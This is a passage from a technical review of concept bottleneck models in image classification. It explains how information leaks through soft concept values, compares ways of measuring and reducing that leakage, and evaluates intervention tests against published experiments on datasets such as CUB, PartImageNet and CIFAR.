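In the example, the answer is 1 in a quarter of the photographs, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. The predicted value determines the answer, so I(ĉ; y) is also 0.811. The true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty in half of the photographs and none in the rest, an average of 0.5 bits, so I(c; y) is 0.311. The leakage is 0.5 / 0.811, or about 0.62. This means that 62% of the information needed for the answer reaches the label predictor through the chest value but is not about the chest.

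The same example shows inter-concept leakage if the tail is also an annotated concept with its own value. The chest and tail are independent, but the predicted chest value reveals the tail in every photograph of a striped bird, so it contains half a bit of information about the tail concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage about the answer can be useful when the concepts are insufficient for the task, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

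Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that covers all concepts at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here *c* and ĉ are the full lists of true and predicted concept values. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know all the true values, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the predicted values. In the example, which has a single concept, the result is 0.5 bits, the same as the numerator of the other score.

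To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. The difference between the classifiers' average losses is the estimate of leakage. They tested this measure on simulated data in which they could set the amount of leakage, with 50 or 200 concepts and up to 10,000 examples. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all configurations, but their quality depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees worked best, while random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a quantity of information. Makonnen and colleagues did not test the measure on real data.

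### Odd and even digits

The best-known demonstration of leakage uses concepts that are absent from every picture. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the training and test data, so the true concept values were the same for every picture. A model using only those values could do no better than guessing, or 50%. The researchers trained the two parts sequentially, so the encoder never received the odd-or-even labels. The model still classified 69% of the digits correctly.

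The encoder had learned that neither concept is ever present, but its probabilities still varied slightly from image to image. They depend on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "present" and "absent", and that distance reflects what the image looks like. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the probabilities with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for the "4" concept and −0.67 for the "5" concept. That component alone can be used to tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

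In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues ran a version with the digits 3 and 4. Their label predictor found the three training pictures with the most similar concept values and took their majority label. Its accuracy was 67% with soft concepts and 50% with hard ones, so all the extra information was in the gradations of the soft values.

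A more natural version of the experiment kept the 3s and 4s in the data. The true concepts then allow about 60% accuracy, because they determine the answer for a fifth of the digits and leave a guess for the rest. Hard concepts reached 60% and soft concepts 64%, so leakage added only about four percentage points instead of 17.

A simpler experiment by Lockhart and colleagues shows how soft concepts can carry extra information. The inputs are points on a plane, in four clusters centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to one of the two upper clusters, and the labels for the four clusters, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label, and hard concepts gave an accuracy of 50%. But a soft concept score that rises with height keeps the four clusters in order, so a label predictor can tell them apart. Soft concepts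 reached 86%, although the encoder had learned only the concept.

### Where the extra information comes from

Leakage is possible because concept values are graded, and the training scheme affects how much of it the model uses. A label predictor trained independently, on true concepts, can't learn what a difference between 0.9 and 0.6 means. A sequentially trained predictor can, but the encoder isn't trained to produce differences that help predict the label, so any leakage is a by-product, as with the digits. In joint training the encoder is also trained to help predict the label, and the weight λ on the concept loss limits how much this affects the concept values. In a preliminary test with simulated data, Makonnen and colleagues found that leakage in jointly trained models fell as λ rose.

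The incentive is strongest when the concepts do not contain everything the answer depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independently drawn numbers were positive. One model was given only two of the three signs as concepts. If those two signs agree, they settle the answer. Otherwise it depends on the third sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a model using only the true concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. With λ at 0.1 or below, the jointly trained model scored above 90%.

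Both concept values partly predicted the sign missing from the model's concepts. The probability that a random case with that sign got a higher value than a random case without it was about 0.75 for each, where 0.5 means the value carries no information about the sign and 1 means it predicts the sign perfectly. In a model with all three signs as concepts, the first two values still scored about 0.65 for the third sign, although the signs are independent. A complete list of concepts therefore reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

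Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed value to the bottleneck to hold the missing information, but the two named values still scored almost 0.7 for the missing sign. The extra value averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and the researchers conclude that it did not reliably match the missing sign. That average is hard to interpret because a value that encoded the sign perfectly but in reverse would score 0, so the evidence for leakage into the named values is firmer.

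An overly simple label predictor can create the same incentive even if the concepts are complete. Many label predictors only compute weighted sums. Suppose a species always has exactly one of two features, a striped chest or a long tail. No weighted sum of the two yes-or-no values separates that species from those with both features or neither. Joint training then rewards the encoder for shifting the values until a weighted sum can separate the species.

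The form of the values also affects how much extra information the task predictor can use. In another simulation by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts allowed an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequential model that passed on unbounded scores (logits) reached 95.9%, and one that converted the scores to probabilities reached 89.5%. The conversion is reversible, so it loses no information, but it makes small differences harder to use. This may partly explain why Koh and colleagues' bird models made more errors with probabilities than with logits. Parisini and colleagues found inter-concept leakage in the concept embedding model, which passes on vectors, in addition to the concept-task leakage that its design deliberately allows.

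### Forty parts and 158 classes

The clearest evidence from real photographs comes from CBM-Bench's results on PartImageNet, where 40 part concepts have to distinguish 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true concepts, and it classified only about 12% of the pictures correctly. This is expected, because knowing only which of the 11 kinds of object a picture shows would give about 7% accuracy if the classes were equally common, and knowing which parts are visible helps a little more.

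The models with hard concepts stayed within this limit, at 9% to 10%, but those with soft concepts scored 71% to 75%. About 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy must come from information that the named parts don't contain. Uncertainty about the parts can explain little of this, since the models rarely mispredicted them.

An explanation such as "a reptile because it has a reptile foot and a reptile head" may therefore be true of the object type, while the model chooses among the reptiles using decimals that have no name. Comparing the model with a label predictor trained on true concepts is also an easy way to check for leakage, because it doesn't require estimating information. However, it works only if the concepts are clearly insufficient. On CUB, the soft and hard models were about equally accurate, which doesn't show whether the soft ones leak.

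Alshami and colleagues also computed the concept-task leakage score, averaged over concepts. The hard models had almost no leakage on any of the three datasets. The soft models had more, especially on the two datasets of parts. Alshami and colleagues suggest that leakage was not higher because the soft models' concept accuracy is nearly perfect, which leaves less room for other information. That explanation fits PartImageNet poorly, because the concept values there predict the class correctly about three times in four despite nearly perfect concept accuracy.

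CBM-Bench adds a measure of purity, which asks whether each true concept corresponds to one predicted value. It first computes the variation of information between a true concept and a predicted value, which is the uncertainty about each that remains when one knows the other:

VI(cᵢ, ĉⱼ) = H(cᵢ | ĉⱼ) + H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ).

It converts this distance into an agreement score of 1 / (1 + VI). Purity is the gap in agreement between the best-matching value and the second best, averaged over the true concepts. If the wing value indicates a striped chest almost as well as the chest value does, the gap is small.

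Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. Part of that advantage may come from how purity is calculated, because a soft value varies among pictures that all show the concept, and this variation raises the second term even if it is pure noise. Purity also falls when the true concepts occur together. For example, two cards that always appear in the same hand would give a gap of zero even for a flawless model. The leakage score does not have this problem because it subtracts the information already in the true concept.

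### Information spread over several values

A leakage score computed one concept at a time can be close to zero even when the values together reveal the class. If *k* values each carry a different part of the extra information, each needs to carry only 1/*k* of it. With PartImageNet's 40 concepts, an average leakage of 0.025 per concept could be enough to identify the class completely, and with the bird models' 112 concepts, less than 0.01 could be.

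The per-concept score can be zero even when the concept values together reveal the answer. Take two concepts that are unrelated to the answer, and suppose that half of the photographs have a bright background, whatever the answer is. The encoder raises the first value slightly if the background is bright. It raises the second value slightly if either the background is bright or the answer is 1, but not both. The answer is then 1 whenever exactly one value is raised, so the two values together determine it, although neither alone gives any evidence about it. The per-concept score is therefore zero for both concepts, whereas the joint measure of Makonnen and colleagues captures all of the leakage.

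Training is unlikely to produce such a perfect code, but there are signs of less extreme spreading. Alshami and colleagues set concept values to zero one after another, starting with those that most affected the answer, and averaged the model's accuracy throughout. On CUB, the concept embedding model averaged 47%, and the other five models averaged between 7% and 11%. On PartImageNet, it averaged 50% and no other model exceeded 9%. The embedding model evidently stores much the same information in many places. A per-concept score would reveal redundant copies like these, but not the complementary pieces in the example with the bright background.

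The joint measure has the opposite weakness. If the true concepts determine the answer, H(y | c) is zero, and so is the measure, no matter what the values contain. This happens in the first example once someone annotates the tail. The chest value still reveals the tail, and its concept-task leakage is still 0.62, but the joint measure drops from 0.5 bits to zero. CUB is close to this case because its species-level concept labels determine the species unless two species share the same list of concepts, so a low joint score on that dataset would be almost automatic. Neither measure is sufficient alone, and the inter-concept score of Parisini and colleagues is needed to detect that the chest value contains information about the tail.

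### Rounding the values

The simplest remedy is to give the label predictor hard concepts, each marked either "present" or "absent". In the first example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become "present", and accuracy falls to 75%, the most that the true concept allows.

A hard value can carry information beyond the true concept only through its errors. If 2% of values are wrong, each carries at most 0.14 bits of extra information, or 5.7 bits across 40 concepts. That would be enough to distinguish about 50 equally common classes if the encoder used its errors to encode the class. On PartImageNet, the hard models scored slightly below the label predictor trained on true concepts, which shows that they did not use their errors this way.

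Mahinpei and colleagues nevertheless warn that hard concepts do not protect completely. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random planes, treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a meaningless concept, and used these concepts to predict whether the digit was even.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

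The hard values became informative because the side of a random plane is evidence about the digit, and this evidence adds up over many planes. This is not leakage in the sense of information missing from the true concept. The leakage is the further gain from soft values, which grew from three percentage points to 14. The first column shows that a long list of concepts can predict an answer well without being relevant to it in any way a person would recognise.

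Rounding removes some legitimate information. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one of the two answers, so uncertainty about the concept is good evidence for that answer. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft concepts and 51.9% with hard ones. The leakage measures would count this uncertainty as leakage, because it helps predict the answer but is not contained in the true concept.

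The proposed remedy keeps only the encoder's uncertainty about the concept. It uses dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and runs the encoder many times on the same input. Each run's output is rounded to yes or no, and the concept value is the share of runs that give a yes. An input far from the boundary gets the same answer every time, so its exact distance no longer affects the concept value. On the dataset with the undeterminable concept, this method reached 95.2% accuracy. On the odd and even digits without 3s and 4s, it stayed at 50%, so it removed the leakage there. The rounding has to come before the averaging, because averaging the unrounded values gave 65% on the same digits. These results are promising, but they come from small networks on points and digits, with encoders trained without the task labels. A jointly trained encoder could learn to encode information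 about the label in its uncertainty.

Rounding each concept separately also loses the connections between concepts. A model that is uncertain between two species may predict a combination of features that neither has. The autoregressive model, which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022, addresses this by predicting the concepts in sequence. As Makonnen and colleagues explain, it can also have a side channel of additional hard values, separate from the named concepts, for information missing from the concept list. The stochastic model also preserves the connections between concepts, but without the slow sequential prediction.

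Both models draw many sets of yes-or-no values for each input (100 in CBM-Bench) and combine the results. This makes limited leakage possible again. A value of 0.9 yields "present" in 90% of draws and a value of 0.6 in 60%, so the combined answer can still depend on the difference. On PartImageNet, little information seems to have leaked this way.

How much accuracy a model loses by using hard concepts depends on how much the concepts explain. In CBM-Bench, the hard models were at least ten percentage points less accurate than the soft ones on Pascal-Part, but no less accurate on CUB. This is what one would expect if the soft models' advantage comes largely from leakage, though Alshami and colleagues also mention that hard models are more difficult to train.

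### Penalising extra information during training

The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues keeps the values continuous but adds a training objective that requires each value to be predictable from its concept, as well as the concept from its value. If knowing that a concept is present is enough to predict its value, the value contains no information beyond the concept.

In practice, each concept value gets a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With the assumptions they make about the distributions, the penalty becomes a squared distance, and the encoder and label predictor together minimise

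T(f(z), y) + β · C(z, c) + γ · Σⱼ (gⱼ(x) − tⱼ)².

Here *t*ⱼ is the target for concept *j*, and *z* is the encoder's output *g*(x) plus random noise, which hides small differences between values. The weight β sets the strength of the concept loss, and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. This is an information bottleneck, a general technique for making a representation keep relevant information and discard the rest. In the example with the chest and the tail, the penalty pulls the two values for striped birds together while the loss on the answer pulls them apart, so the result depends on γ.

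To measure what remained, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some annotated features from the concept list. They estimated the share of uncertainty about a withheld feature that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table gives this share for withheld features related to the answer, followed by answer accuracy. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects in controlled scenes, CIFAR-10 small photographs of ten kinds of object, and AwA2 photographs of animals.

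| Dataset | Standard | Minimal, weak penalty | Minimal, strong penalty | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 24.9% | 28.2% / 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 18.4% / 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 18.2% / 68.9% |
| CUB | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.4% / 73.5% | 3.9% / 75.5% |
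| AwA2 | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 88.7% | 1.6% / 89.9% |

A strong penalty removed all measurable extra information in the two controlled datasets, and accuracy fell to about the level of the model with hard concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop shows the predictions no longer rely on unnamed features, so they don't consider it a defect. The penalty removed much less extra information on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it barely changed the amount. They acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot.

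The autoregressive model seems to retain as much extra information as the standard one, in apparent contradiction to CBM-Bench, because Almudévar and colleagues measured the encoder's output before rounding. The label predictor never receives this extra information, as the model's low accuracy on the first two datasets confirms.

The concept values in standard models even carried information about withheld features unrelated to the answer, reducing uncertainty about those features by 7% in MPI3D and 21% in Shapes3D. The minimal model eliminated this leakage even with a weak penalty, because nothing in training rewarded keeping the information.

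On Shapes3D with a weak penalty, only 2.5% of the information about the withheld features remained, but accuracy was still 100%, compared with 30% for models with hard concepts. The concept values must have carried the object's shape, which was the answer and was not among the withheld features. So a low figure in this test doesn't rule out substantial concept-task leakage.

CBM-Bench provides independent evidence of the same problem. Alshami and colleagues trained a minimal model that scored 72% on PartImageNet, six times what the true concepts permit, so the model was not actually minimal, at least with the penalty they chose. Their version also predicted 72% of the concepts correctly on CUB, compared with about 96% in the experiments of Almudévar and colleagues, so the method appears sensitive to its settings. Choosing γ is difficult because the features that leak are usually unannotated.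 Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing it with measures that need only the concept annotations, such as how closely the overall pattern of values resembles the pattern of true concepts. This measure tracked the leftover information well across models on all five datasets.

Other penalties act on the relations between concept values. Concept whitening, for example, rotates a network's internal features so that each concept lies along its own axis and the axes are uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 is below 4. They aligned two axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left the others free. They could still predict all three digits below 4 from any of the axes. Correlation only captures straight-line relationships, so two uncorrelated values can still contain information about each other. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising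 mutual information instead, if the concepts are independent. For concepts that naturally occur together, this would also remove information that belongs to them.

A leakage loss would add an estimate of leakage to the training objective. Makonnen and colleagues suggest this use for their measure but have not tested it. The estimate comes from two trained classifiers, one of which would have to adapt as the encoder changes at every training step. The loss would also miss inter-concept leakage when the true concepts already determine the answer.

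## What happens to the answer when concept values are changed

The label predictor can use concept values in ways that have little to do with their names, even if every value is well grounded and free of leakage. The architecture guarantees only that the label predictor computes the answer from those values. Interventions test whether it uses each value as the concept the value is named after. If it uses a value as "striped chest", correcting that value when it is wrong should usually improve the species prediction.

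### The procedure

Let S be the set of concepts to correct. The researcher replaces the predicted values of the concepts in S with the annotated ones, keeps the encoder's predictions for the rest, and runs the label predictor again:

ŷ = f(c̃), where c̃ⱼ = cⱼ if *j* is in S, and c̃ⱼ = ĉⱼ otherwise.

Repeating this on a test set with more and more concepts in S gives an intervention curve, which plots accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and ends where every concept value comes from the annotations. At that point, the image no longer affects the answer in a standard model.

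An intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the world, so it does not test whether a concept causes the outcome.

If the label predictor receives probabilities or yes-or-no values, the replacement value is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Logits have no maximum or minimum, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent", a choice they call ad hoc.

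### Correcting knee and bird concepts

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in the same order for every patient. They found the order by correcting each concept alone on validation data and ranking the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. This is a large effect, given that the best bottleneck model and the standard network differed by only about 0.02 without corrections.

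Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten concepts were corrected. Corrections made the input to its label predictor more like the data that predictor was trained on, but they made the input to the other models' label predictors less like their training data.

Corrections did not always help. The joint x-ray model in the main comparison had a concept-loss weight λ of 1. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the model's concept values no longer matched the annotations well. When they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, accuracy without corrections stayed similar, but corrections helped less, even with independent training. The researchers could not explain why. They concluded that concept accuracy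 and task accuracy are not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

For the birds, they corrected concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours, because a person would name the colour. They chose the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, and the independent model again benefited most. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits made more errors at first but responded better to corrections, so the percentile rule was probably part of the problem.

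### Which concepts to correct first

A user will rarely check all 112 concepts, so the order in which they correct them matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to choose that order. The simplest picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, this rule halved the species error after 12 corrections, while a random order needed 43. The gap was smaller when they corrected whole groups of concepts, where the rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and a random order needed 11.

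Uncertainty alone ignores whether a concept matters for the answer. Another rule therefore estimates how much each correction would change the prediction:

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ).

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept *i*, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The rule tries both possible values of the concept and weights each resulting change by the predicted probability of that value. It worked best on SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, although its advantage over a random order was smaller there. It requires 2*k* + 2 passes through the label predictor, or 226 for the bird model, but these take little time compared with consulting an expert.

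Correcting the largest mistakes first worked very well on every dataset. A program can only do this if it is given the true concept values. A user can do something similar by scanning the list of concepts for mistakes, but has to check every one.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that the best rule for choosing which concepts to correct depends on the data. With the stochastic model, correcting five concepts chosen by uncertainty raised accuracy on CUB to 87.9%, compared with 84.4% for a rule that picks the concept expected to make the answer most certain. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the second rule reached 78.7%, compared with 71.4% for choosing by uncertainty.

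### Carrying a correction over to related concepts

In a standard model, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. If a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, the predicted probability of a black throat stays the same, although the two often occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a model that also updates the other concepts. It describes each image as a mixture of typical combinations of concepts, or profiles, such as "black all over". Concepts are independent within a profile, but confirming one changes how likely each profile is, which changes the predictions for the others.

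Let πₖ be the weight of profile *k* before any correction, and Lₖ the probability that this profile gives to the user's corrections. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is

πₖ · Lₖ / Σₗ πₗ · Lₗ.

Suppose two profiles are equally likely. In one, a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other each has a probability of 0.1. Once the user confirms the black crown, the probability of the first profile rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the model's probability of a black throat rises from 0.5 to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

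On CUB, five corrections chosen by uncertainty raised this model's accuracy from 72% to 96.9%. The stochastic model, which also updates related concepts after a correction, reached 87.5%, and a standard model with hard concepts reached 76.8%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections. The paper attributes this to the model's approximate update, which pushes the corrected concept's score to a fixed value and moves all related scores with it, sometimes in the wrong direction.

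The gain on CUB is probably larger than it would be on other datasets, because with species-level labels, finding the right profile nearly identifies the species. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over the whole curve was 84.5% for the latent class model, 83.0% for the stochastic model and 81.9% for the standard one.

### When the corrections contain the answer

The species-level labels also make the curve hard to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that the 112 labels fully describe each species. A label predictor that had memorised every species' labels could therefore identify the species once it received all the true values, so high accuracy at the end of the curve does not show that it weighs the features sensibly.

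The simulated corrections also contain information that a user may not have. The program looks up a photograph's labels by its species, so each correction partly reveals the answer. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a yes-or-no correction provides at most one bit. Eight well-chosen corrections could in principle identify the species without the photograph.

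This is less of a problem for the knee x-rays. Their concepts also nearly determine the grade, but most annotations come from the individual image rather than the grade.

A fairer benchmark is a classifier that receives only the corrected values and never sees the image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues require a model to do at least as well as the best such classifier:

average accuracy after correcting S ≥ average of P(y | c_S),

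where c_S are the true values of the corrected concepts and P(y | c_S) is the probability of the correct answer given those values in the original data. They call this bounded intervenability. To approximate the best classifier, they trained a small network on true concepts with some of the inputs hidden at random. If a model's curve lies no higher than this benchmark, the user could enter the same corrections into the small network and get equally good answers.

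Real users also make mistakes, but the simulations by Koh and colleagues assumed that they do not. Koh and colleagues tried to avoid correcting parts that a photograph does not show, but they describe two different procedures for this. One leaves the predictions for hidden parts unchanged, and the other sets them to "absent". The second changes the model's input, so the two could give different curves.

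*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates mistakes by randomly reversing some of the user's answers. The table shows accuracy on CUB averaged over the whole curve.

| Model | No mistakes | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hard concepts | 96.0% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Stochastic | 98.0% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Latent class | 99.3% | 95.9% | 82.3% |
| Latent class, allowing for mistakes | – | 97.4% | 93.7% |

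When 20% of the answers were wrong, the models that carry corrections over lost their advantage, presumably because they also carry over mistakes. The version in the last row uses the error rate to discount answers that don't fit the others, but it has to be given that rate. A rate of 20% may be realistic for this dataset, given how often the crowdworkers disagreed with the species-level labels. But actual disagreements are unlikely to be random, because people confuse similar colours and misjudge hidden parts. In their dermatology and blackjack experiments, Furby and colleagues studied corrections made by people.

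Finally, the curve gives no evidence about grounding. A correction replaces the encoder's value whether that value came from the chest or the background.

### Entering wrong values

If correcting concept values can reveal the answer, one remedy is to enter wrong values too. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses correct and wrong values as a paired test. A model that bypasses its concepts should gain little accuracy from correct values and lose little from wrong ones. When all values were wrong, the concept embedding model lost less accuracy than a model called LDCBM, which suggests that the embedding model relies less on the concept values a user can edit. The paper also considers another explanation for the difference, that LDCBM's bottleneck has a larger capacity.

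A large loss is good evidence that the label predictor uses the concept values, but it is not always desirable. A model that ignores an implausible correction may keep a user's mistake from affecting the answer, as the latent class model does when it allows for wrong answers. The test can't distinguish such a model from one that gets its answer from other information.

### Comparing predicted concepts with true ones

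A simpler test uses only the two ends of the intervention curve. It compares the model's label accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when every concept has its true value. If the label predictor relies on what the concepts mean, true values should raise accuracy. A drop suggests that it relied on something in the predicted values that the true values lack. In the earlier example with the long tail, correcting a striped bird's value from 0.6 to 1 would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

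*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applies this test to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the standard model with hard concepts rose from 62% to 75%. A label-free model, which learns its concepts without human annotations, became much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.7% without corrections to 85.1% after ten and 77.8% after 50. Its average across all numbers of corrections was 66.5%, so its accuracy must have fallen much further as the remaining 93 concepts were corrected.

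The paper concludes that the label-free model leaks strongly. The test alone is weaker evidence for this, because the model's concept values are continuous scores with no natural value for "present". The test replaced each score with the average score of training images that had the same concept label, and a list made entirely of averages may be unlike any input the label predictor was trained on. The "true" concepts are also imperfect, because they come from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, rather than from people.

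A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. On CUB, the true concept labels identify the species so well that substituting them can improve a model's answers even if its predicted concept values contain a lot of extra information.

### Shuffling the concept labels

The same paper supports its conclusion with another test, which retrains the model after giving each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. The labels keep their overall frequencies and still occur in the same combinations, but they are unrelated to the image or its class. A model that can classify only through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing.

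On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, the latent class model and the standard model with hard concepts both scored 1%, and the stochastic model scored 5%. The label-free model scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with the correct labels. It can evidently classify the images without meaningful concepts, which makes leakage a much more likely explanation for its fall in accuracy on true concepts.

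Because the test requires retraining, it shows what a type of model can do when its concepts are useless. A model trained on correct labels might still use its concepts. The test is most useful as a warning, since a high score means that ordinary accuracy is no evidence that the concepts contribute anything.

### Deleting concepts in order of influence

None of the tests so far shows how many concepts the answer depends on. The deletion test in CBM-Bench, already mentioned as a sign of information spread over several values, addresses this. Alshami and colleagues chose the order of deletion by each concept's influence,

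u(k) = average of |s(x) − s₋ₖ(x)|,

where *s* is the label predictor's score for the correct class and s₋ₖ is the same score with concept *k* set to zero. They ranked the concepts separately for each class. If the answer depends on a few concepts, accuracy should collapse quickly.

The concept embedding model was the least sensitive on Pascal-Part, as it was on CUB and PartImageNet. Its accuracy averaged 42% over the deletions, compared with 11% to 19% for the other models. Alshami and colleagues conclude that hard models, by contrast, rely on a few concepts, but the evidence for this is weaker. On CUB, the hard models' accuracy averaged 7% to 9%, only slightly below the standard soft model's 10%. On PartImageNet, the hard models were only about 10% accurate before any concepts were deleted.

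In a hard model, zero means "absent", so deleting "striped chest" marks the chest as having no stripes. In an embedding model, a vector of zeros means neither "present" nor "absent". This mismatch may explain some of the difference in sensitivity.

Alshami and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with every value at zero and restoring the most influential concepts first. On CUB, the standard model averaged 74% during this process, more than the 70% it scores with all its concepts in place. This is probably because the ranking depends on the correct class, so restoring concepts in that order favours the correct answer.

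CBM-Bench also gives each model an "intervention risk", which adds up its leakage, its lack of purity and the share of attribution that falls outside the right region. This score is computed without any interventions, so it is a prediction of how they will work. Like the attribution score, it depends on the choice of attribution map.

### Corrections on noisy images

Corrections would be most useful when the model struggles with an unusual image that a person can still read, such as a grainy x-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by setting up to 10% of the pixel values in the test images, chosen at random, to their minimum or maximum. They then corrected the concepts as usual.

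With all concepts corrected, the standard model was equally accurate on noisy and clean images. This has to be so, because its label predictor then receives the same fixed values in both cases. The concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on the noisy images even after every correction. It computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and combines them:

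ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · cᵢ⁻(x).

A correction sets the probability p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the selected vector still depends on the image *x*. On clean images, the extra information it carries about the image helps when the concept list is incomplete. On noisy images, the label predictor receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, even after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning.

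Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus an image-dependent one, and multiplies the second by 1 − H(p̂ᵢ). H is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.08 at 0.99. The image-dependent vector therefore has little effect when the concept prediction is uncertain, as it often is on noisy images. Among the models that pass on extra image information, only MixCEM usually matched or exceeded the classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. With the others, a user could often have got better answers by entering the corrections into that classifier instead.

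MixCEM also responded better than the embedding model to corrections on blurred, shrunken and rotated images, but its predictions were still not robust. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, changing at most 5% of the pixel values reduced MixCEM's accuracy without corrections from 75% to 30%, and the embedding model's from 74% to 24%. The simulated corrections are optimistic here too, because they come from the dataset's labels rather than from someone looking at the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if noise prevents the expert from identifying a concept.

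In another experiment, they set the weight of MixCEM's concept loss to zero, so that nothing directly trained the model to predict the annotated concepts. Its accuracy still rose strongly with corrections, because a separate training term rewarded correct answers from the true concept labels. A label predictor can therefore learn to use corrections well even if little in training pushes the encoder to produce the right concepts, so we can learn little about the encoder from a rise in accuracy with corrections.

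### What each test can detect

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct some concepts | A label predictor that ignores true values or responds to them wrongly | Poor grounding; leakage, if the labels give away the answer; mistakes by real users |
| Enter wrong values | Answers that bypass the editable concepts | Whether a weak response is bypassing or useful resistance to mistakes |
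| Compare predicted with true concepts | Reliance on information missing from the true concepts | Leakage, if true labels identify the answer; whether a fall comes from unfamiliar input values |
| Shuffle labels and retrain | A type of model that can classify without meaningful concepts | Whether a model trained on correct labels uses them |
| Delete the most influential concepts | Whether the answer depends on a few values or many | Whether those values mean what their names suggest |
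| Correct concepts on altered images | Image information that survives corrections and misleads the label predictor | Extra information that remains helpful; concepts a person could no longer read |

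## Models with incomplete concept lists and the dispute over harmless leakage

A model that computes its answer only from named concepts needs a list that contains everything the answer depends on. If nobody annotated scales, for example, the model will struggle to pick out reptiles. A list is complete if the image *x* adds nothing about the answer *y* once we know the true concept values *c*:

I(y; x | c) = 0.

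*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real concept lists are incomplete. Annotating every training image with many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. Automatic methods for finding concepts do not solve this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

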